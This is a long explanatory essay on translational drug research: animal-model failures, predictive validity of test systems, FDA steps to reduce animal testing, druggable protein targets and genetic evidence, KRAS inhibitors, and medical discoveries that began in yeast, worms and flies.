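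Scientists also often tested stroke drugs on young, healthy animals, although most stroke patients are old and have other illnesses. This problem is separate from species differences and careless experiments, since even a flawless study of young mice may teach scientists little about old people. The timing of treatment can also differ. In studies of cardiac arrest, animals received drugs about 9.5 minutes after their hearts stopped, compared with about 19.4 minutes for patients. Scientists could use older animals or wait longer before treating them, but either would cost more. Convenience therefore affects how scientists use mice, as well as their choice of species and sex.

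Some published findings don't hold up even before anyone tests them in people. *Managing risks in drug discovery* describes two attempts by drug-industry researchers to check published work. Begley and Ellis could confirm the main findings of only 6 of 53 landmark cancer studies. In more than two thirds of the 57 drug projects that Prinz and colleagues reviewed, major discrepancies with the published data led their company to end the project. Differences between species can't explain these failures, because the researchers were repeating the laboratory work. The exact rates are doubtful, since people disagree about what counts as reproducing a result.

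Other failures are hard to blame on bad experiments. Natalizumab worked against multiple sclerosis in both animals and people, but the animal studies missed a severe side effect caused by a virus. Rodents do not carry the virus, so more careful experiments on them would have missed the side effect too.

Ineichen and colleagues lean towards weak design in both animal studies and early clinical trials as the main reason so few treatments win approval. They point out that promising treatments drop out as trials become stricter, and that several treatments that looked good in animals and small trials, such as melatonin for stroke, have not become standard care. This explanation is plausible, but the pattern would look much the same if species differences were to blame, because a small, uncontrolled trial may report a benefit that isn't there and so hide the fact that a drug that works in mice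 does nothing for people. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to run rigorous animal studies of many treatments and see whether the results predict trial outcomes better than those of less rigorous ones did. There is a hint that they would in research on a cancer-killing virus, where tumours shrank in 80% to 100% of animals and 0% to 24% of patients, and the more rigorous studies showed smaller effects.

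### Predictive validity

Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, compare the benefit of improving drug test systems with the benefit of using them to test more drugs. They start from the fact that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research halved about every nine years between 1950 and 2010, even though chemists and biologists became much faster at making and testing candidate drugs.

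Their explanation is based on predictive validity, which they express as the correlation, ρ, that a test's scores would have with the outcome that matters if samples were large enough to remove chance. Predictive validity differs from reliability, since a reliable test can give the same wrong answer every time.

In their model each candidate has a score $Y$ in the test system and a true merit $R$ in patients. Both follow a normal distribution, and the correlation between them is ρ. A company takes a candidate into trials if its score reaches a threshold $y_t$, and the candidate works if its merit reaches $r_t$. The share of chosen candidates that work is

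$$PPV = \frac{P(Y \ge y_t \text{ and } R \ge r_t)}{P(Y \ge y_t)}$$

Suppose that one candidate in a hundred would work in patients and that the company can afford ten trials. If it chose at random, it could expect 0.1 successes. If it runs every candidate through the test system and takes the ten with the best scores, the model gives these numbers of successes on average:

| Candidates tested | Successes in ten trials if ρ = 0.4 | Successes in ten trials if ρ = 0.5 |
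|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| 10,000 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| 100,000 | 2.1 | 3.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.8 | 4.6 |

A company that tests 100,000 candidates with the worse system can expect about two successes. Testing a million would raise this to 2.8, while increasing the correlation by 0.1 and still testing 100,000 would raise it to 3.4.

On average, a candidate's merit in patients is only ρ times its test score, and a candidate needs a merit of about 2.3 to work. The ten best of 100,000 candidates score about 4 standard deviations above the average, so with ρ = 0.4 their expected merit is about 1.6. The ten best of a million score about 4.5, which raises their expected merit to only 1.8. Keeping 100,000 candidates but raising ρ to 0.5 would raise the expected merit of the ten best to 2.0.

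With 1,000 candidates, a gain of 0.1 and a tenfold increase in testing are worth about the same. Scannell and Bosley claim only that the gain of 0.1 is worth more across much of the range they studied, and they say that most people in drug discovery would consider a difference of 0.1 too small to notice. Their model treats the whole sequence of laboratory and animal tests as one score, because nobody tests 100,000 drugs in mice. Other assumptions about the distributions usually gave similar results.

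Adding a second test can lower the share of chosen candidates that work in patients if the second test agrees closely with the first but only weakly with results in patients. Agreement with an old mouse model therefore doesn't show that a new one is valid.

Scannell and Bosley suggest two reasons why poor test systems persist. Managers can easily count the compounds a laboratory has tested, but can at best make an educated guess about the predictive validity of a new animal model, so they tend to manage what they can count. This is a streetlight effect in how companies judge their own work. Good test systems may also fall out of use, because once a system has led to effective drugs, companies move to diseases that nobody can treat, where the remaining systems are worse. Both explanations are hypotheses, and nobody has measured the predictive validity of enough test systems over time to confirm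 that it has fallen.

Seok and colleagues compared how genes respond in mice and people, so the inflammation dispute provides no measurement of predictive validity, which depends on whether treatments rank in the same order in both species. Mice could differ from people in most gene responses and still show which of two drugs is better, if both drugs act on a process that the species share. They could also resemble people in most gene responses but differ in the one that matters for a treatment.

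### Cancer drugs that came through mice

Mouse experiments can lead to effective treatments when mice suit the question, as they did for immune checkpoint drugs. T cells carry proteins that act as brakes, keeping the immune system from attacking the body. In 1996 James Allison's laboratory reported that mice rejected their tumours when given an antibody that blocks one of these brakes, CTLA-4. Many cancer specialists doubted that the immune system could do this in people. In 2011 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved ipilimumab, an antibody against human CTLA-4, after a trial in which it lengthened the lives of people with advanced melanoma. Tasuku Honjo's laboratory in Kyoto found another brake, PD-1, and learned what it does partly from mice that lacked it. Drugs that block PD-1 now treat many cancers. Allison and Honjo shared a Nobel Prize in 2018.

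Researchers used the mice to find out whether releasing a brake on T cells lets them attack a tumour, which is a question about mechanism. They did not need the mice to predict the right dose or which patients would benefit. Shaw Warren, who led the 2013 inflammation study with Seok, takes a similar view in Harvard Magazine's *Mouse model doesn't work for human inflammatory diseases*. He says that mice have been valuable for studying specific genes, pathways and mechanisms, but that extrapolating from them to complex human diseases is risky.

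Scientists sometimes disagree about which successes to credit to mouse research. Critics of the 2013 study pointed to drugs that block TNF, an inflammatory protein, and help people with rheumatoid arthritis and inflammatory bowel disease. Warren, Tompkins and colleagues (2013) rejected the example in *Reply to Cauwels et al*. Lists of successes also leave out the treatments that cured mice but did nothing for patients.

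### Regulators and animal tests since 2025

Before a company tries a new drug in people, it must give the FDA evidence that the drug is reasonably safe. For decades that evidence came mainly from animals. In December 2022 Congress changed the law to recognise other methods, such as human cells on chips, organoids (small clumps of tissue that imitate an organ) and computer models. The FDA calls these new approach methodologies.

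In April 2025 the FDA published a roadmap for reducing animal tests of drug safety, starting with monoclonal antibodies, drugs modelled on proteins that the immune system makes. Sara Gerke, a legal scholar, says in Technology Networks' *Experts Urge Caution as FDA Moves Away From Animal Testing* that the roadmap's main goal is to make animal testing the exception within three to five years. The NIH announced the same month that it would set up an office to promote research methods based on human biology, and in July it said it would stop issuing calls for proposals only about animal models.

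In March 2026 the FDA issued draft guidance on how companies should validate the new methods. According to dpa-AFX's *FDA Releases Draft Guidance On Alternatives To Animal Testing In Drug Development* (2026), these include tests on zebrafish and worms, so not all of them are strictly "non-animal". In April the FDA said it had met its main goals for the roadmap's first year. dpa-AFX's *FDA Achieves Goals In Reducing Animal Testing In Drug Development* (2026) lists draft guidance on using fewer monkeys in antibody development and a formal partnership with the NIH. It also gives the agency's main argument, that more than 90% of drugs that pass animal studies never win approval.

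Most recently, on 21 September, the FDA (2026) issued a rule that replaces terms such as "animal tests" in its regulations with "nonclinical tests". The rule does not ban animal studies or change how much evidence a company needs. The agency also opened a database with 25 examples of the new methods in use. The FDA will withdraw the rule and start a slower procedure if it receives significant objections during the comment period. Rise for Animals' *FDA Wants to Drop "Animal" from Its Rules. Let's Lock It In* (2026), from a group that campaigns against animal experiments, welcomes the rule but considers it only a beginning, and wants Congress to pass the FDA Modernization Act 3.0.

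The roadmap and the rule concern safety tests, but better safety tests would not have prevented the many failures in stroke and inflammation that happened because the drugs did not work. The FDA's 90% figure is the share of drugs that fail after animal studies, and it does not measure how many would have failed after any other kind of test. Ineichen and colleagues suggest comparing animal research with medical devices, which companies develop largely without animals, and think the devices' success rate might be just as modest.

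Gerke calls the three-to-five-year goal "likely overly optimistic" because nobody has shown that the new methods are at least as good as animal tests. RAPS's *Experts say FDA's plan to reduce animal testing is already seeing success* reports that experts are more positive about the first year, but see problems in scaling up the methods and getting regulators in other countries to accept them. In Scannell and Bosley's terms, a chip that can test thousands of drugs a week is of little use if its results correlate poorly with results in patients. Gerke suggests that companies could run animal tests and the new methods side by side until there is enough data to compare them. If the companies then recorded how each drug did in people, regulators could estimate the predictive validity of both.

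## Drug targets: what followed from choosing proteins that are easy to drug

Companies usually choose the protein a drug will act on before they test the drug in mice or people. Chemists know how to make drugs for only some kinds of protein, and companies have kept returning to those kinds. This may be a streetlight effect, but it may also be good sense, since a drug can't work by acting on a protein that no molecule can reach. Companies' records offer a way to judge, because they show which choices led to approved drugs.

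### What makes a protein druggable

Most pills contain small molecules, which can pass through the wall of the gut and into cells. A small molecule usually works by settling into a pocket in a protein. *Pharmacological manipulation of transcription factor protein-protein interactions* describes a good pocket as deep, water-repelling and large enough for a drug-like molecule to bind tightly. A deep pocket touches the molecule on several sides, so many weak attractions together hold it firmly. On a flat surface the molecule has fewer points of contact and soon comes loose. Oprea, Bologa and colleagues (2018) note in *Unexplored therapeutic opportunities in the human genome* that making such a drug is also harder if it has to keep two proteins apart.

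A good pocket may already be occupied. Kinases, enzymes that attach phosphate groups to other molecules, have a pocket for ATP, which supplies cells with energy. If a drug competes with ATP for this pocket, the concentration at which the drug fills half the pockets is

$$K_{\text{cell}} = K_{\text{drug}}\left(1 + \frac{[\text{ATP}]}{K_{\text{ATP}}}\right)$$

where $K_{\text{drug}}$ is the concentration that would be enough if there were no ATP, $[\text{ATP}]$ is the concentration of ATP in the cell, and $K_{\text{ATP}}$ is the concentration at which ATP alone fills half the pockets. *Is It Time to Retire the Term “Undruggable”?* (2026), a review that has not yet been through peer review, puts $K_{\text{ATP}}$ at a few micromolar for a typical kinase and the ATP in cells at more than 1,000 micromolar. If $K_{\text{ATP}}$ is 5, the drug has to be about 200 times as concentrated in a cell as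 in a test tube without ATP. Chemists have overcome this problem many times, and the FDA has approved 100 small-molecule kinase inhibitors.

Antibodies don't need a pocket, because they can bind to a patch of a protein's surface. But they are too large to enter most cells, so they mainly reach proteins that cells release or display on the outside. Patients also have to take them by injection or infusion.

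Whether a protein is druggable depends on the kind of drug. Doctors can already inject a drug that blocks the protein FcRn, yet some chemists call FcRn undruggable because they don't expect anyone to make a pill that does the same. Others use "undruggable" to mean that nobody has made a drug yet, that current methods can't produce one, or only that making one would be very hard.

### Estimates of the druggable genome

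Andrew Hopkins and Colin Groom introduced the idea of the druggable genome in 2002. They took the targets of approved drugs, added related proteins and arrived at about 3,000 human proteins, according to *Analysis of in vitro bioactivity data extracted from drug discovery literature*.

Later estimates mostly extended this method. *Uncovering Druggable Targets in Aortic Dissection* uses a list of 4,479 genes. Of these, 1,427 encode targets of drugs that are approved or being tested in people, and 682 encode proteins that bind drug-like molecules and closely resemble approved targets. The other 2,370 encode proteins that cells release or that lie outside cells, where antibodies can reach them. *Is It Time to Retire the Term “Undruggable”?* starts from 2,134 genes whose proteins are already known to bind a drug-like molecule well, then adds the other genes in the same groups. The total depends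 on which classification defines the groups and how finely it divides the genes.

*Proteome-Wide Identification and Comparison of Drug Pockets for Discovering New Drug Indications* looks for pockets in protein shapes predicted by AlphaFold, an AI system, regardless of protein family.

| Method | Druggable genes or proteins |
|---|---|
| Relatives of approved drugs' targets (2002) | about 3,000 |
| The same idea, with more proteins that antibodies can reach | 4,479 |
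| Relatives of proteins with a good ligand, lowest estimate | 3,402 (17% of genes) |
| Relatives of proteins with a good ligand, highest estimate | 6,338 (32% of genes) |
| Predicted pockets, three programs agreeing | 4,069 |
| Predicted pockets, most generous program | 11,378 |

Estimates that judge a protein's druggability by its relatives depend on which families chemists have already worked on. If chemists have found a good ligand for one member of a 40-protein family, all 40 count as druggable, but if nobody has worked on the family, none do. In the finest classification in *Is It Time to Retire the Term “Undruggable”?*, 6,535 of 7,467 families have no member with a good ligand. Some of these families may be hard to drug, and chemists may never have tried others. Predicting druggability from a protein's pockets partly avoids this problem, but some programs find nearly twice as many druggable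 proteins as others, and filling a pocket does not always change what the protein does.

### The four target development levels

Oprea and colleagues built a different kind of classification for an NIH programme on neglected members of druggable families. It sorts proteins by how far research on them has progressed:

- **Tclin**: an approved drug works by acting on the protein.
- **Tchem**: no approved drug is known to work this way, but a small molecule binds the protein strongly. The cut-off is 30 nanomolar for kinases, 100 for two families of receptor, 10,000 for ion channels and 1,000 for most other proteins. A lower figure means tighter binding.
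- **Tbio**: no known molecule meets the cut-off, but biologists know something about the protein. For example, they may have confirmed that mutations in its gene cause an inherited disease or shown by experiment what it does.
- **Tdark**: the protein meets none of these conditions.

| Level | 2018 | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tclin | 601 (3%) | 685 (3%) | about 700 (3%) |
| Tchem | 1,402 (7%) | 1,930 (9%) | about 1,900 (9%) |
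| Tbio | 11,086 (55%) | 11,867 (58%) | about 12,300 (60%) |
| Tdark | 7,031 (35%) | 5,932 (29%) | about 5,500 (27%) |

The 2018 figures come from Oprea and colleagues, the 2023 figures from *Clustering rare diseases within an ontology-enriched knowledge graph*, and the 2026 figures from *Is It Time to Retire the Term “Undruggable”?*.

The levels reflect how much scientists know about a protein, not how much it matters. Because the number of papers on a protein helps determine whether it is Tbio or Tdark, citing the Tdark share as proof that scientists neglect important proteins would be circular. Oprea and colleagues did check the levels against patents and NIH grants, which are not part of the definitions, and found that Tdark proteins had the fewest of both.

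According to NCATS's *Pharos400 readme*, which accompanies the May 2026 release of the NIH database, 2,137 proteins had moved to a higher level since an earlier release. Of these, 1,320 went from Tbio to Tchem and only 28 reached Tclin, the top level. Some of the moves may reflect better records rather than new experiments. A gap between Tchem and Tclin is also to be expected, because turning a molecule that binds a protein into an approved drug takes years of trials.

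### Familiar families and crowded targets

G protein-coupled receptors (GPCRs), ion channels, nuclear receptors and kinases together make up nearly half of the Tclin proteins in Oprea and colleagues' data but only 7% of all human proteins. GPCRs sit in the cell's outer membrane and pass on signals from outside. Ion channels let charged atoms through membranes. Nuclear receptors switch genes on or off when a hormone or similar molecule binds to them.

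| Family | Proteins | Tclin | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear receptors | 48 | 18 | 38% |
| Ion channels | 355 | 126 | 35% |
| GPCRs, without smell receptors | 406 | 96 | 24% |
| Kinases | 634 | 50 | 8% |
| Other transcription factors | 1,400 | 0 | 0% |
| All human proteins | 20,120 | 601 | 3% |

Some of this has a physical cause. Many GPCRs and nuclear receptors evolved to bind small natural molecules such as hormones, so they already have pockets that a drug can fill. Most other transcription factors, the proteins that control which genes are active, bind DNA and other proteins and usually have no such pocket.

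*Pharmacological manipulation of transcription factor protein-protein interactions* estimates that just over half of drugs act on GPCRs, nuclear receptors or ion channels, with 27% acting on GPCRs alone. Estimates for GPCRs vary with what the analyst counts. *Do GPCRs constitute the target of 30% of newly approved drugs* traces the popular 30% figure to Hopkins and Groom, who gave it for marketed drugs but got 25% when they included experimental ones.

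Revenue is even more concentrated. Oprea and colleagues linked $3.4 trillion of drug sales between 2011 and 2015 to 325 targets. The top 20 targets accounted for about half of those sales, led by the inflammatory protein TNF with $163 billion.

Companies also crowd onto the same targets, both within these families and outside them. L.E.K. Consulting's *Is biopharma doing enough to advance novel targets* (2026) counted about 10,000 drugs in development at the end of 2024 whose targets were known. Only 37 targets, about 2% of the targets, had 50 or more drugs each, and together they accounted for roughly a quarter of the pipeline. LifeSciVC's *Biotech Wisdom Of The Crowds* (2025), a post on a venture investor's blog, counts more than 300 cancer programmes on PD-1 or its partner PD-L1 and more than 200 obesity programmes on GLP-1, the hormone that the new weight-loss drugs imitate. The author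 thinks this herding has sped up in recent years. But PharmaVoice reports that Ian Lloyd, who writes the data company Citeline's annual review of drug development, sees the big companies' pipelines starting to diverge, although most companies still work in most areas.

Crowding can have causes other than a streetlight effect. Companies copy PD-1 drugs because they work, and a later drug may be safer, cheaper or easier to take. But the 300th programme probably adds less for patients than a drug for a new target would. Hoelzemann and colleagues' model shows how companies can reach this result without any bias.

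Dunham gives some evidence that ease of study also affects drug development. The gene properties that predict publications, combined with data on model organisms, also predict which genes already have an approved or preclinical drug. As with publications, we can't tell from this prediction whether the cause is the genes' ease of study or their importance.

### Following programmes from target to approval

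Drug programmes provide a better test because they can fail. After laboratory and animal work, a company tests a drug's safety in a small number of people (phase I), looks for signs that it works (phase II) and compares it with an existing treatment or a placebo in a larger trial (phase III). If the results are good, the company applies for approval. Analysts can follow thousands of programmes through these phases and look for what the successful ones had in common.

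In *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024) compared drug programmes from a commercial database with evidence from human genetics. They counted each pairing of a target with a disease as one programme, which gave them 29,476 programmes, all added since 2000. They collected 81,939 links between genes and traits, some from genome-wide association studies (GWAS) and some from Mendelian diseases, which a mutation in a single gene can cause. A programme had genetic support if human genetics linked the target's gene to the same disease or a very similar one.

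Their main measure is relative success,

$$RS = \frac{X_G / N_G}{X_N / N_N}$$

where $N_G$ and $N_N$ are the numbers of programmes with and without genetic support that entered a phase, and $X_G$ and $X_N$ are the numbers that moved on to the next. To get the figure for the whole journey from phase I to approval, they multiplied the figures for the separate phases. If 10% of unsupported programmes won approval and 26% of supported ones did, relative success would be 2.6, which is the value they found.

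Genetic support helped least in phase I and most in phases II and III, where companies test whether a drug works. We would expect this if genetic support shows that the protein contributes to the disease. The advantage was 3.7-fold for Mendelian evidence, where the responsible gene is usually clear. For GWAS evidence, the advantage grew with certainty about which gene the variant was linked to, but it hardly depended on how strongly the variant affected the disease.

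One objection is that a successful drug may prompt geneticists to study its target, so the success would come before the genetic evidence. *Human genetics as a model for target validation*, which discusses a 2015 study, considers this unlikely to explain the whole result, because GWAS scan the whole genome regardless of which drugs exist, and support from GWAS alone still went with 1.8 times the success rate. Another objection is that nearly all of this work is retrospective. *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* points out that the companies in these datasets mostly did not choose their targets because of genetics, so it remains unclear how much they would gain by doing so. King, Davis and Degner (2019), in *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?*, tested whether genetic evidence predicted later successes and found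 that Mendelian evidence did.

The 2.6 figure also comes only from programmes that had reached trials, so it isn't the chance that a gene from a GWAS will lead to a drug. Minikel and colleagues show how low that chance can be for type 2 diabetes. Of 19 genes with Mendelian links to the disease, four (21%) are targets of approved diabetes drugs. GWAS had linked 217 genes to the disease before 2020 and have added 645 since. Only one gene in the first group and two in the second are targets of approved diabetes drugs and have no Mendelian link.

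### Whether companies now choose such targets

At the end of 2022, 4.8% of active programmes in phases I to III had targets with genetic support, compared with 4.2% of those that companies had ended. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, so it is not good evidence that companies have started to favour such targets.

Minikel and colleagues estimate that companies have run human trials on only 1.1% of genetically supported pairings of a gene and a disease. This figure overstates the neglect, because many of the genes encode proteins that no current drug can reach. Most of the evidence is also recent, and in the past it took an average of 13 years to get from a genetic discovery to a first trial.

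The better evidence comes from 1,147 proteins that have genetic support for at least one disease and against which companies have tested a drug in people. Companies had pursued only 373 of them (33%) for a supported disease, and programmes for unsupported diseases outnumbered those for supported ones by 17 to 1. Difficulty in binding the proteins can't explain this, since a drug already existed for each one.

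The ratio of 17 to 1 also has innocent explanations. Genetic evidence links a protein to a few diseases at most, but a company could try a drug for hundreds. Some diseases lack treatments so badly that a weak lead is worth trying. Companies do much better than chance, since the odds that they have tested a pairing of protein and disease are 11 times as high if it has genetic support. But when a company tested the same drug for several diseases, the odds of getting further were 82% higher for those with genetic support, so companies often lacked useful information or did not use it.

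Companies have tested 44% of the genetically supported pairings between a kinase, a familiar type of drug target, and a cancer, compared with 1.1% of genetically supported pairings overall. This suggests that companies choose which genetic leads to follow by how easy the protein is to drug, although cancer also attracts more investment than most diseases.

### KRAS, from undruggable to approved drugs

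KRAS shows what can happen when scientists persist with a protein that looks out of reach. In the early 1980s they found that mutated genes of the RAS family, which includes KRAS, can make human cells cancerous. The KRAS protein is a switch for cell growth that is on while it holds a small molecule called GTP and turns off when it breaks GTP down. Cancer mutations keep it on. KRAS mutations drive over 90% of pancreatic cancers, according to *FDA Approves Daraxonrasib for Pancreatic Cancer* (2026), from the New York cancer hospital Memorial Sloan Kettering.

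Chemists could not use the obvious pocket on KRAS, where GTP binds. GTP is plentiful in cells and binds KRAS far more tightly than ATP binds a kinase, so a competing drug would need an impractically high concentration to work. The rest of the protein's surface seemed too smooth for a drug to grip, as mindbodygreen's *Why This Pancreatic Cancer Breakthrough Could Transform Treatment Across Tumor Types* recounts.

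In 2013 Kevan Shokat's laboratory in San Francisco reported a pocket in KRAS that earlier structures had not revealed. It lies next to the amino acid cysteine that one mutation, G12C, introduces. A drug can bond permanently with this cysteine, so it doesn't have to compete with GTP. Sotorasib works this way, and in 2021 it became the first KRAS inhibitor to win FDA approval, for lung cancers with G12C. That mutation is rare in pancreatic cancer.

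Daraxonrasib works on many forms of RAS. It acts as a "molecular glue", attaching to a common protein called cyclophilin A, and the pair blocks RAS while it is switched on. Dnews' *Σημαντική εξέλιξη στον καρκίνο του παγκρέατος* describes this mechanism and reports the trial's results in detail. The trial compared daraxonrasib, taken as a pill, with more chemotherapy in 500 patients whose pancreatic cancer had spread and who had already had chemotherapy. The risk of death at any given time was 60% lower with daraxonrasib, and tumours shrank substantially in 31.6% of patients, compared with 11.2% on chemotherapy.

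In metastatic pancreatic cancer, median survival was 13.2 months on daraxonrasib, compared with 6.7 months on chemotherapy, and the FDA approved the drug in August 2026 (OncLive, *FDA Approves Daraxonrasib for Metastatic Pancreatic Ductal Adenocarcinoma*, 2026). The median time before the cancer grew or the patient died was 7.2 months, compared with 3.6 on chemotherapy (Shroff, *Daraxonrasib extends survival in metastatic pancreatic cancer*, 2026). The benefit is large for this disease, but most patients still died of it.

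*Daraxonrasib’s Expanding Reach Signals a New Phase of RAS Inhibition* (Wahner, 2026) reports that developers are now turning to earlier treatment, other tumours and combinations with other drugs. The company behind daraxonrasib is also running a phase 3 trial of zoldonrasib, a drug for the G12D mutation, according to Fierce Biotech's *Revolution’s much-hyped RAS inhibitor hits key survival goals* (2026).

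"Undruggable" described what chemists could do at the time, and it stopped being true of KRAS after about 40 years. Companies then moved fast, and by May 2025 LifeSciVC had counted more than 150 KRAS programmes. But scientists never neglected KRAS, so it can't show that neglected proteins would yield drugs given the same effort. It is also an example chosen because it succeeded. The tumour-suppressing protein p53 is at least as famous, and progress there has been slower. An experimental drug, rezatapopt, restores one mutant form, but chemists have not repeated this with the other medically important mutants.

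### Prudence or bias

The argument for preferring druggable proteins is that a medicine needs a molecule that acts on its target as well as a target that matters in the disease. *Is It Time to Retire the Term “Undruggable”?* presents it as a reasonable default that a new target is more likely to work out if its family has had earlier successes, because chemists can reuse their tests, protein structures and compound collections.

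A rough calculation shows how this can outweigh genetic evidence. Let $m$ be the chance that chemists find a usable molecule and $s$ the chance that a programme with such a molecule wins approval. The chance of a medicine is $m \times s$. If genetic support multiplies $s$ by 2.6, an unfamiliar protein with support beats a familiar one without it only if

$$\frac{m_{\text{unfamiliar}}}{m_{\text{familiar}}} > \frac{1}{2.6} \approx 0.38$$

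If chemists find a molecule for 40% of familiar proteins and 10% of unfamiliar ones, the ratio is 0.25, and a familiar protein is the better bet even if only the unfamiliar one has genetic support. If they find one for 20% of unfamiliar proteins, the ratio is 0.5, and the unfamiliar protein with genetic support is the better bet. The calculation leaves out costs and the value of a first drug for a disease, and it assumes that the 2.6 would hold for proteins unlike those that companies have already tested. Genetics still matters when choosing among familiar proteins, because $m$ is about the same for all of them.

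Nobody knows the value of $m$ for unfamiliar proteins, because companies rarely publish searches that found nothing. The long record of success in familiar families is weak evidence, since chemists have tried much harder there. Oprea and colleagues suspect a vicious circle, in which scientists avoid a protein because they lack good molecules for studying it, and nobody makes the molecules because so few scientists are interested. They also list exceptions. Scientists identified the natural partner of the leptin receptor in 1995, and regulators approved a drug that acts on the receptor in 2014. S1PR1 took 12 years to get from a similar discovery to fingolimod, a treatment for multiple sclerosis. These cases show that an obscure protein can become a drug target in one or two decades, but not how often that happens.

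A fair test would compare a random sample of proteins from families without drugs with a matched sample from familiar families. Researchers would give both samples the same money, time and range of methods, and publish every failure. If chemists found molecules for the unfamiliar proteins less than about 38% as often as for the familiar ones, companies' preference for familiar families would look prudent even for targets with genetic support. A much higher relative rate would mean that companies had assumed the unfamiliar proteins lacked binding pockets when too little effort had gone into finding them.

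## Yeast, worms and flies: tracing medical discoveries back to simple organisms

Drug companies keep to familiar proteins because earlier drugs that targeted them worked. Biologists who study yeast, worms and flies also choose what is easy to study, but their choice seems better justified. Yeast cells divide about every two hours, worms become adults within days, and a laboratory can keep thousands of flies in bottles. None of these organisms gets breast cancer or leukaemia as people do, but treatments for both diseases can be traced partly to experiments on them.

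Supporters of this research usually cite a few famous chains of discovery that each began with a question about the organism's own biology.

| Organism | What biologists were studying | Medicine and year of FDA approval |
|---|---|---|
| Yeast | How a cell divides | Palbociclib for breast cancer, 2015 |
| Worm | Why certain cells die as the animal grows | Venetoclax for leukaemia, 2016 |
| Fly | How an embryo lays out its segments | Vismodegib for skin cancer, 2012 |
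| Fly | How an embryo tells its back from its belly | None directly |
| Worm | How RNA switches genes off | Patisiran for a nerve disease, 2018 |

### Cell division in yeast

In the late 1960s Leland Hartwell realised that he could study cell division in baker's yeast by disabling the genes that control it. A cell that cannot divide leaves no descendants to study, so he used temperature-sensitive mutants, whose altered protein works when the cells are cool and fails when they are warm. He could grow a strain in the cool, warm it up and see at which stage the cells stopped dividing. According to the Nobel Assembly's *Press release* (2001) on the prize he later shared, he found more than a hundred genes for cell division this way. One of them, CDC28, controls the first step.

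Paul Nurse used the same approach in fission yeast, which diverged from baker's yeast more than a billion years ago, and found a gene called cdc2 that does the same job as CDC28. To look for a human version, Lee and Nurse (1987), in *Complementation used to clone a human homologue*, put a large collection of human genes into fission yeast cells with a faulty cdc2 gene. Only cells that received a working substitute could grow, so Lee and Nurse did not need to guess in advance which human gene it would be. The gene they found made a protein very similar to the yeast one.

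The protein is a kinase now called CDK1. Meanwhile, Tim Hunt had discovered a protein in sea urchins that builds up and disappears with each cell division, which he named cyclin. A CDK becomes active when a cyclin binds to it, so the rise and fall of cyclins sets the timing of division. Human cells have several CDKs and about ten cyclins. In many breast tumours, CDK4 and CDK6, together with cyclin D1, drive the cells to keep dividing.

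The 2001 press release mentioned that doctors were already testing CDK inhibitors in patients. Those first drugs did badly. *Targeting the cyclin-dependent kinases (CDK) 4/6 in estrogen receptor-positive breast cancers* (Finn, Aleshin and Slamon, 2016) recounts that flavopiridol, the most studied of them, blocked many CDKs at once, did little against tumours and caused a severe loss of white blood cells. Some of those CDKs help cells copy genes into RNA, which healthy cells also need to do. Palbociclib is much more selective, blocking CDK4 and CDK6 at a concentration at least 500 times lower than it needs to block CDK2.

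Biologists learned what CDKs do from yeast, but they could not have learned from it which ones to block in a breast tumour. The evidence for choosing CDK4 and CDK6 came from mammals. Mice without CDK4 or cyclin D1 resisted some kinds of breast cancer, although their mammary glands could still develop. Finn's group tried palbociclib on a large panel of human breast cancer cells, and those with oestrogen receptors were among the most sensitive.

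### Cell death in a worm

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a transparent worm about a millimetre long, so a biologist with a microscope can follow every cell from the egg onwards. John Sulston did this and found that the same cells die at the same points in every worm, which meant the deaths had to be under genetic control. Robert Horvitz joined Sulston and Sydney Brenner in 1974 and began a systematic search for the genes, according to the Nobel Prize's *Award ceremony speech*. The search was easier because, as *Caenorhabditis elegans for research on cancer hallmarks* notes, the worm survives well when the cells that should die stay alive, so the mutants live and breed.

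By 1986 Horvitz's team had found two genes, ced-3 and ced-4, that the worm needs for these deaths. A third gene, ced-9, protects cells. Cancer researchers had already found its human relative, BCL-2. *PD-1*, a history of a different cancer discovery, recounts that Yoshihide Tsujimoto and Carlo Croce first identified BCL-2 at a broken chromosome in human lymphoma cells, and that an Australian group then found that it keeps cells alive without making them multiply. In 1992 biologists showed that ced-9 and BCL-2 are similar in structure and function. The next year they matched ced-3 to a family of human enzymes. In 1997 they showed that Apaf-1, the human relative of ced-4, can also lead to cell death, according to *Visualization of scientific production in Caenorhabditis elegans*.

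In 1998 Barbara Conradt and Horvitz reported the last piece, the trigger, which is a protein called EGL-1. It binds to CED-9 and stops it from holding back CED-4, as *Over Fifty Years of Life, Death, and Cannibalism* explains. In the worm, then, EGL-1 disables CED-9, which frees CED-4 to activate CED-3, which kills the cell. EGL-1 binds to CED-9 through a short stretch called BH3, and some human proteins have the same stretch.

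BCL-2 protects many cancer cells from death, so chemists set out to imitate BH3 with a small molecule. *Venetoclax in Acute Myeloid Leukemia* dates the first such molecule, ABT-737, to 2005. Its successor, navitoclax, could be taken as a pill, but it also blocked a relative of BCL-2 that platelets need, so patients' platelet counts fell. Venetoclax blocks BCL-2 much more selectively. *Tagging of C. elegans apoptosis activator EGL-1 BH3-only* treats its success in leukaemia as a sign of how important this pathway is.

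Worm research deserves only part of the credit for venetoclax. The drug's target, BCL-2, was discovered in human tumours, and once the Australian group had shown what it does, someone might well have tried to block it without knowing about worms. Horvitz's work contributed the order of events in cell death and the idea that a drug could set off a death programme that cells already contain.

### Hedgehog, Toll and small RNAs

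In 1980 Christiane Nüsslein-Volhard and Eric Wieschaus reported a search for the genes that lay out a fly's body. They fed male flies a chemical that damages DNA, bred families from them and examined the embryos for missing or muddled segments. One kind of mutant was covered in short bristles, so they called the gene hedgehog. Other biologists found versions of it in vertebrates in 1993. The same search in flies had also found a gene called patched, which normally holds back the Hedgehog signal. In 1996 geneticists found that people with an inherited tendency to develop basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer, have a faulty copy of patched.

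The clue to the drug vismodegib came from sheep in Idaho. Ewes that ate a wild corn lily had given birth to one-eyed lambs. The chemical responsible, cyclopamine, blocks Smoothened, a protein that passes on the Hedgehog signal. Vismodegib blocks the same protein.

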